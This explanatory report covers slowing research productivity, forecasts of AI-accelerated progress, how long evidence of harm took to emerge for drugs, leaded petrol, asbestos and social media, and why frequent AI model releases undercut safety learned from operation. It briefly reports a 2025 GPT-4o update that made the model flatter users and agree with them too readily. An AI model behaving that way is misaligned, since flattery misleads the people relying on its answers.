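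In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population and technology drove this acceleration by reinforcing each other. More people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted could feed more people. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and growth in output per person fell back to 1.3 percent a year between 1973 and 1998.

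Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) finds a similar rise and fall in the United States, where output per hour grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. Gordon argues that electricity, cars, running water and modern medicine changed nearly every part of daily life, and that most of these changes could happen only once. Computers and phones changed a narrower range of things, mainly communication, entertainment and office work. He regards the faster growth between 1996 and 2004 as a temporary exception. The latest yearly figure, 2.1 percent, is above his average for 1970 to 2014 but well below his average for 1920 to 1970.

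Official statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, so growth since 1970 may have been faster than measured. But they also missed much of the value of electric light and antibiotics, so correcting the statistics might not remove the slowdown.

### More researchers for the same progress

Slower growth is surprising because the world has far more researchers than it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a simple equation to connect the two:

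growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. Research productivity is the percentage growth per researcher. If 100 researchers once kept a technology improving by 5 percent a year and the same growth now takes 1,000, research productivity has fallen by 90 percent.

The number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on computer chips every two years rose more than 18-fold after the early 1970s. A 2017 draft of the study estimates that research productivity fell 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent a year for crop yields. Research on corn and soybeans grew between 6-fold and more than 20-fold, depending on which research is counted, while yields grew no faster. Measured by years of life saved per scientific paper or clinical trial, research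 productivity for cancer and heart disease also fell by about 5 percent a year. For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

Clancy notes some exceptions in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Cotton and wheat yields kept rising for long periods with little increase in research, and some medical research became more productive for a while before 1990. Clancy also considers whether the study measures the wrong thing, since chip research has aims other than density. But this would explain the whole decline only if the share of chip research devoted to density had fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent.

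A deeper objection is that the equation treats each new idea as a percentage improvement. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10 percent to a collection of ten recipes but only 1 percent to a collection of 100, without becoming less inventive. Bloom and colleagues accept that their question is really whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A finding that it takes ever more effort still matters, because people have come to expect exponential growth.

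Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily slow growth, as *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* explains. If research productivity falls by 5 percent a year, growth stays constant if research effort rises by 5.3 percent a year and accelerates if effort rises faster. Past increases in effort were mostly just enough to keep progress steady. A 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which Clancy reviews, found the same pattern in machine learning. The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress.

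### Disruptive papers and breakthrough patents

Other researchers have tried to measure how original new work is. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, studied 45 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They assumed that people who build on a disruptive work stop citing what came before it. For each work, they looked at later works that cite it, its references, or both:

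disruption score = (later works that cite only this work − later works that cite both) / all the later works

If six later papers cite only the work, two cite both the work and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Average scores fell by more than 90 percent for papers and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents, depending on the field.

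Missing data can produce the same result. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work appears to cite both the paper and its references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that this explains much of the decline, because missing references are more common for older works. The patent data begin in 1976, for example, so a patent from 1980 that cites only patents from before 1976 appears to cite nothing. The critics checked original documents and found references that the database lacked, including 16 in one patent from 1986.

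A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), argues that scores still fall after accounting for works without references. The original study also found a decline in the wording of papers and patents, which missing references cannot explain. Disruptiveness may therefore have declined, but the reported drop of more than 90 percent is probably too large.

Even a real decline in average disruptiveness wouldn't mean fewer breakthroughs. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, notes that Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed stable. Journals published many more ordinary papers over the same period, which pulled the average down.

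Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million US patents granted between 1840 and 2010 instead of using citations. They considered a patent important if its wording had little in common with patents from the previous five years and much in common with patents from the next ten. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which thousands of later patents repeated. They corrected for differences between years, called the top 10 percent of patents breakthroughs, and divided the number of breakthroughs by the US population.

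Breakthroughs came in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric light. The second, from 1920 to 1935, centred on chemicals and plastics. The third began around 1985 with computers, genetics and telecommunications. This looks more like a series of bursts than a steady acceleration, and it conflicts with the idea of a long decline. Poets&Quants (2019) reports that Papanikolaou and colleagues agree with Gordon that productivity growth has slowed but consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier ones.

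The method works reasonably well on about 250 famous inventions, which on average rank above roughly three quarters of all patents, although it puts Morse code and pasteurisation in the bottom fifth. Its results for recent decades are less certain because companies began to patent software much more often. A patent followed by many similar ones looks influential even if their number reflects a change in legal habits.

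### A century of progress in a decade

AI could change the trend by adding researchers much faster than population growth or university training can. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless governments or companies agree to slow AI down.

Their argument starts with growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running costs fall roughly tenfold and the available computing grows 2.5-fold. The tenfold figure is probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues found a 5.3-fold yearly fall in price for science questions, which would put the growth at about 13-fold a year, still far faster than the growth in human research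 effort.

AI adds little to total research effort at first but soon supplies most of it. At the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use, if humans start with 100 units of research effort and AI with 1, the total rises from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two. This assumes that AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, which they expect within two decades and perhaps within one.

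They then allow for ideas getting harder to find, and for researchers duplicating each other's work when many tackle the same problems. With both effects included, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, the computing used to train models stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has already begun to speed up its own development.)

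The main weakness is that research needs more than thinking. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for thinking and six for experiments. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take six months. To finish it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the experiments to one month. Construction is a similar limit, because only a few rounds of building chip factories and power lines fit in a decade.

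MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these delays by requiring ten times as much research effort, which their conservative scenario easily supplies. But this assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, which is false if an experiment takes a fixed time and nothing can replace it. Their better reply is that AI could choose more informative experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, while investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually automate them.

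They also argue that the average pace across fields matters, not the pace of the slowest field, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This argument holds if progress means the number of discoveries. It is weaker if progress means output per worker, because theorems can't replace the housing, energy and medical treatment that people need.

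### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics and theoretical computer science need no laboratory, and computers can check many of their proofs. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found or helped find proofs that settled several of the most famous open problems in both fields.

| Month in 2026 | Problem | Open since | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | 2000, as a prize problem | the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force |
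| October | 3SUM hypothesis | 1990s | computers can find three numbers that add up to zero slightly faster than experts had assumed |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach, on the usual assumptions |
| November | VP versus VNP | late 1970s | certain algebraic calculations have no efficient method |
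| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | the prime numbers follow a precise statistical pattern |

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November, Aaronson reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP and VNP differ.

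In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years, and AI contributed to solving two in three months. Because the list was made before any of the problems were solved, the objection that Kurzweil's milestones were picked afterwards applies much less to it. These results are strong evidence for the part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about fields without laboratories, and they had named mathematics and computer science as likely to speed up most.

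A theoretical advance may have little practical effect for some time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for decades by reducing the exponent in the running time for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even ignoring the new method's overheads, so it won't make software noticeably faster.

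By contrast, Scannell finds in a report for the OECD that drug research has become less productive by a range of measures, including the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending. Scannell cautions that averages can mislead, because most new drugs offer only small benefits and a few offer large ones.

Even if AI designed a perfect drug in an afternoon, human trials would still take roughly two to six years, so a ten-year development process would become only about two to five times as fast. But a long wait for each drug doesn't limit how many drugs arrive each year. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI chose candidates that succeeded twice as often, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. To produce many more than that, drug companies would need more patients and hospitals for trials, or regulators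 willing to accept shorter trials.

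## How long evidence of harm took to arrive for past technologies

Even years of human trials miss some of a drug's dangers. Roughly a third of the new drugs that US regulators approved between 2001 and 2010 were later withdrawn or given new safety warnings, and the first such action typically came about four years after approval. Companies sold asbestos and leaded petrol without any such trials, and governments took decades to act on the harm.

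### The parts of the delay

Five steps take time between a product's launch and action against a harm it causes. Enough people have to use the product for the harm to occur in noticeable numbers (exposure). The harm then has to develop in each person, or in society as a whole (latency). Someone has to notice an unusual pattern (detection) and rule out other explanations for it (proof of cause). People with the power to act then have to believe the evidence and act on it (acceptance). The time to evidence of harm runs from launch to proof, so it doesn't include any delay in acceptance.

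Wide use speeds up exposure and good records speed up detection, but neither shortens the delay between exposure and harm. More time for research won't help if officials have the evidence and don't act on it.

### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose n people try a product and none of them suffers a certain injury. If each user's risk of the injury is p, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

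(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three estimates how high the risk of an event could be when no cases have been seen. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one report and 12% in another.

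If a drug trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of an injury, the upper limit on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, it could injure as many as 10,000 of them, though the real number may be zero. According to Fortune (2017), the trials behind US drug approvals typically involve fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A trial of that kind could find no injuries even if the risk were 3 in 1,000, and it would miss any that take a year to appear.

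The rule also assumes that the injury is easy to recognise. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises that to 1.2 percent. Among 10 million users, the drug would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks a year, but a trial would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### How late drug warnings come

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) followed 548 drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999. Lasser and colleagues searched 26 yearly editions of a standard reference book for new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. By 2000, 10.2 percent of the drugs had received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. Many had been on sale for only a few years,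 so the researchers also estimated the share over a full 25 years, at 20 percent. Half of the new warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

The other main study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), followed 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It used a broader definition of a safety event that also included the FDA's public safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the products, or 32 percent, had at least one event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half ranged from 2.5 to 6.0 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the evidence usually changed how doctors used a drug without removing it from the market.

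These medians probably understate the full delay, because they leave out warnings issued after the studies ended. Lasser's group later extended its work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009 and, according to The Hospitalist, found that half of all boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years.

Better monitoring may have helped reveal some harms sooner. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require studies and track drugs after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. But across all the drugs, the difference in timing was not statistically significant.

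A warning about one drug can also be slow to reach similar drugs. Lasser and colleagues found that the heart drug timolol received a boxed warning in 1983 about the danger of stopping it suddenly. Two drugs of the same class, metoprolol and atenolol, got the same warning in 1985 and 1987, and three others still did not have it in 2000.

### Leaded petrol, asbestos, diethylstilbestrol and rofecoxib

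| Product | Market entry | First warning | Decisive evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1965 to 1979 | US limits ordered in 1973, phase-out complete in 1995 |
| Asbestos | 1879 (start of large-scale mining) | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 for lung cancer, 1960 to 1964 for mesothelioma | UK dust rules in 1931, ban in 1999 |
| Diethylstilbestrol | 1941 | 1953 | 1971 | US warning against use in pregnancy in 1971 |
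| Rofecoxib | 1999 | 2000 | 2000 or 2004, depending on the standard of proof | withdrawn in 2004 |

In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who had developed the lead additive, replied that the company had no experimental data but expected the average street to be almost free of lead. About a dozen workers at the plants that made the additive died within the next few years.

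At a government conference in May 1925, a state health official argued that 27 months of public use of leaded gasoline would have revealed any poisonings. But lead builds up slowly in the body, and nobody had measured its effects on the public. A committee then studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the companies that made and promoted the additive conducted or paid for all the research on it.

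Detecting the harm from lead therefore took up most of the delay, but only because no independent researchers were looking for it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Earlier industry studies had missed this because their supposedly unexposed comparison groups had also absorbed lead. Once federal money became available in the 1970s, Herbert Needleman and colleagues took less than a decade to link lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ scores. Researchers could probably have done much of this work decades earlier. Without independent research, the public would have learned very little from another 20 years of sales.

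Leaded petrol was phased out partly for a reason unrelated to children's health. Lead ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors announced in 1970 to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and Algeria became the last to stop in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, but people took even longer to accept that asbestos was harmful. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, shows that signs of harm were available much earlier. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injured lungs among asbestos workers in 1898. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only one of ten people in his workroom still alive,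 but nobody checked his story. When the government finally studied 363 workers, it found lung scarring in 66 percent of those employed for at least 20 years and in none of those employed for less than four.

That study led to dust rules in 1931, but by 1968 Britain had prosecuted only two companies under them. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, yet Britain did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1999. According to a Dutch estimate made for Greenpeace, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030.

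Gee and Greenberg also describe the "latency lacuna". Factories gradually became less dusty, so by the time workers fell ill, their employers could say that the illness came from conditions that no longer existed. After each improvement, it again took time to learn whether the new conditions were harmful. A 1965 study of one factory suggested that its improved conditions might have eliminated the danger completely, but not enough time had passed for cancers to appear in workers who had known only those conditions.

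Diethylstilbestrol (DES), an artificial oestrogen, is the clearest case of harm that took years to develop in the body. Doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and it caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, usually when the daughters were in their teens or twenties. A case report, *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, puts the risk at about 1 in 750.

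In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues published a randomised trial in which about 840 pregnant women took DES, a synthetic oestrogen. If DES caused vaginal cancer in about 1 in 700 daughters exposed in the womb, the women's roughly 420 daughters would have produced about 0.6 cases, so even a trial that followed them for 20 years would more likely than not have found none. Doctors recognised the danger only because the cancer was almost unknown in young women. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston compared eight young women who had the cancer with 32 who did not. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 women's mothers had.

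Dieckmann's trial had shown by 1953 that DES didn't prevent miscarriages. If doctors had stopped prescribing it then, they would have protected the daughters of later patients years before anyone could prove that the drug caused cancer. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* attributes the neglect of the trial's result to a widely accepted theory that low oestrogen caused miscarriages. About 25,000 pregnant women a year still received the drug in the 1960s, according to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*.

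Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused heart attacks, which are common, so most of the delay came from proving that the drug was the cause. It went on sale in 1999. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart, and the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group.

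Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial designed to test whether it prevented bowel growths found nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as with a placebo. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the earlier trials and calculated that by the end of 2000 these already showed about 2.3 times the normal risk of a heart attack. If they are right, nearly four of the drug's five years on the market were due to delay in combining and accepting existing evidence. In 2005 the FDA's David Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The tens of thousands of extra heart attacks looked like ordinary ones to individual doctors, so the danger was harder to notice than that of DES, which eight patients were enough to reveal.

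### Social media and adolescent mental health

Facebook launched in 2004, and researchers still disagree about whether social media has harmed teenagers' mental health. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Critics reply that social media use and mental illness may have risen at the same time without one causing the other, and that studies of individuals find only small effects.

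One of the best studies supporting Haidt's side is *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so the study could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In a large experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

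On the other side, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson later combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect that was not statistically different from zero. Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch object that many of these experiments asked people to give up social media for only a few days, when withdrawal might make them feel worse.

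A small average effect can hide a larger one on some teenagers, and surveys taken at one moment can't show whether heavy use causes unhappiness or the reverse. Experiments on individuals can also miss what would happen if a whole group quit. A girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with friends who still use it, but if her whole class quit, they might all spend more time together. The evidence makes it fairly likely that social media does a small average harm to adults and students, but it doesn't establish that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

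The main obstacle is proving that social media caused harm, partly because the product kept changing. The study of colleges gives unusually good evidence of cause, but it covers a website that students mostly opened on computers, before the "like" button and endless short videos. TikTok in 2026 is a very different product. As with asbestos, the strongest evidence is about conditions that have largely disappeared. Australia barred under-16s from major platforms in December 2025, before the dispute was settled.

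### Early evidence that AI weakens skills

Researchers have begun to measure one slow harm of AI, the loss of skill among people who rely on it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

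The study is good evidence of a decline, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed. For example, the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have missed more growths. Three months is too short to tell whether the skill would keep declining, level off or return with practice. The AI marked growths on a screen, so the result may not apply to people who use language models.

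A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause, but covers a much shorter time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI users averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. AI users who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but this may be because people who wanted to learn asked more questions.

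Because participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not, the assistant probably caused the difference in scores. But the experiment measured what people learned in one session, not whether they lost skills over several years. Together, the two studies make loss of skill plausible enough to test in longer trials. These would need to test how well people work without AI at regular intervals, and to include a group of people who rarely use it, who are becoming harder to find.

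### How many models would pass

Budzyń and colleagues used data that ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and published in August 2025. Evidence on drugs also takes years, so we can use the median from Downing and colleagues to see how a similar delay would compare with the pace of AI releases. In 2026 the major companies typically released a new top model every 74 days, so the number of generations that would pass is

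4.2 years / 74 days = 1,534 / 74 ≈ 21

| Time to evidence | New top models at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|
| 1.8 years (Doernberg and colleagues, recent drugs with early actions) | 9 |
| 2.5 years (lower quartile, Downing and colleagues) | 12 |
| 4.2 years (median, Downing and colleagues) | 21 |
| 6.0 years (upper quartile, Downing and colleagues) | 30 |

Whole-number versions of AI models come 11 to 13 months apart. If only those count as generations, AI goes through four or five during the median delay, while a drug goes through none because its molecule doesn't change.

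The calculation assumes that harms from AI take as long to find as harms from drugs, but nobody knows whether they do. Some harms would also carry over from one model to the next. For example, people may lose skills by handing their work to any capable assistant, and a better model could make that worse. But someone would have to show that a finding about the old model still applied to the new one, and the company could reply, perhaps correctly, that it had fixed the problem.

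### What a billion users can reveal

A company that runs its own chatbot can record every conversation, which gives it a large advantage over drug regulators in detecting harm. Doctors report fewer than 10 percent of suspected drug reactions to the FDA, according to an estimate that Lasser and colleagues cite. If one user in a million suffers an obvious harm each day, a service with a billion daily users has 1,000 cases a day, while a trial of 3,000 people would have about one a year.

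People notice common, visible faults quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained at once, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Companies can also give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results, which helps them detect faults and prove what caused them.

But logs are much less useful for identifying harms that also happen for other reasons. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, which may have made some worse and helped others. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who don't use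 ChatGPT and so don't appear in its logs.

Logs also don't record what happens after a person closes the app. The Polish doctors' decline appeared only in examinations done without AI, so logs of AI use could not have revealed it. Nor do logs show harms to people who never used the product, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system or a pensioner who loses money to an AI-written scam. People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no central record.

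Logs of how people use AI products help only if someone examines them for harm and can publish the result. AI companies hold most of these logs, and outside researchers usually see only what the companies choose to share. OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations, for example, became public because the company released them.

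## Why safety learned from operation depends on stable designs

Aviation has one of the most successful systems for learning from failures, and investigators publish most of what they find. Fatal accidents per flight are about sixty times rarer on the newest generation of airliners than on the first jets. The system works partly because thousands of aircraft of the same design fly for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to the others.

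### How aviation learns from accidents

The learning cycle has four steps. Pilots, mechanics and controllers report faults and near misses. Investigators study serious accidents with the help of flight recorders. If they find a fault in the design, regulators can order every airline that flies it to make the same repair. Everyone then keeps counting accidents to see whether the repair worked.

Learning from accidents can be slow. In 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and investigators could not find the cause. A second 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1996 the crew of a third regained control and landed, so investigators could question the pilots and examine an intact aircraft. In 1999 they concluded that a jammed valve had probably moved the Pittsburgh aircraft's rudder opposite to the way the pilot intended,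 and in 2002 US regulators ordered a redesigned rudder control for the 737. The investigators could combine evidence from the three events because all three aircraft had the same kind of valve. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airline association still worries that late investigations are holding back improvements.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages. The averaging periods end in 2025 for the two newer generations and in the last years of heavy use for the two older ones.

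| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | fly-by-wire controls, with software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Some details fit the idea that engineers were correcting known causes of accidents. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 percent between the second and third generations, after better navigation displays and terrain warnings arrived. Accidents from loss of control fell by 91 percent between the third and fourth generations. But training, regulation and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so better aircraft can't explain the whole decline. Airbus also has an interest in the result,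 since its aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 because investigators had not settled the cause. Including it would probably raise the newest generation's rate from 0.04 to about 0.05.

It takes many years of flying to show that accidents are this rare. By the rule of three, an aircraft type needs about 21 million flights without a fatal accident to show that its rate is below 0.14 per million, which would take 21 years at a million flights a year. If the manufacturer replaced it with a substantially different design after two years, the count would have to start again after only 2 million flights.

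### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Regulators want the most dangerous kinds of failure in an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. The limit is strict because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing could support such a claim. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing and we know nothing else about it. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

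T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. That would take one computer about 114,000 years, or 10,000 computers more than 11 years.

An even chance is also a low standard. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures happen less than once in a billion hours, a system must run for about 3 billion hours without failing. The commercial jets covered by Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) have flown just under 2 billion hours in total since 1959.

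Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used an even stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is then

10 / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10 billion hours

Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure on a single machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

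Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first and the rest are harder to find. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repair.

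Faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but engineers must then show that the simulation is realistic and detects wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini still think their basic conclusion holds.

A system can be safe before anyone can prove it. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first fourth-generation airliner. *Design for Validation* quotes a British official whose agency had certified the A320 admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software. The paper calls the move to such software premature, yet the fourth generation has the lowest accident rate of the four. That record took decades to build, and by the end of 2023 fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 257 million flights, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*.

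### How many miles a driverless car needs

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

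Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer, because testers have to distinguish two low rates. If driverless cars had a death rate 20 percent below the human one, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars halved the death rate, the study would need about 1.1 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so showing a 20 percent reduction in injuries takes 161 million miles.

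A bigger fleet would shorten the wait. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover nearly 9 billion miles in 14 years. But those miles can be added together only if the cars drive about as safely at the end as at the beginning, and no company would leave its software unchanged for 14 years.

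### When past use counts as evidence

Engineering standards let manufacturers use a product's history as evidence of safety, under strict conditions. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 calls this a "proven in use" argument. For the most critical parts, it requires fewer than one incident per billion hours. A part with no incidents needs about 1.2 billion hours of use to show this at the standard's 70 percent confidence level. The manufacturer must know exactly which version the record covers, collect failure reports reliably and analyse any later change. Under DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, manufacturers face similar requirements and also have to assess whether the new use resembles the old one.

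Using a product in a new setting can invalidate its safety record, even if the product hasn't changed. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On its first flight in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to handle. The navigation system shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

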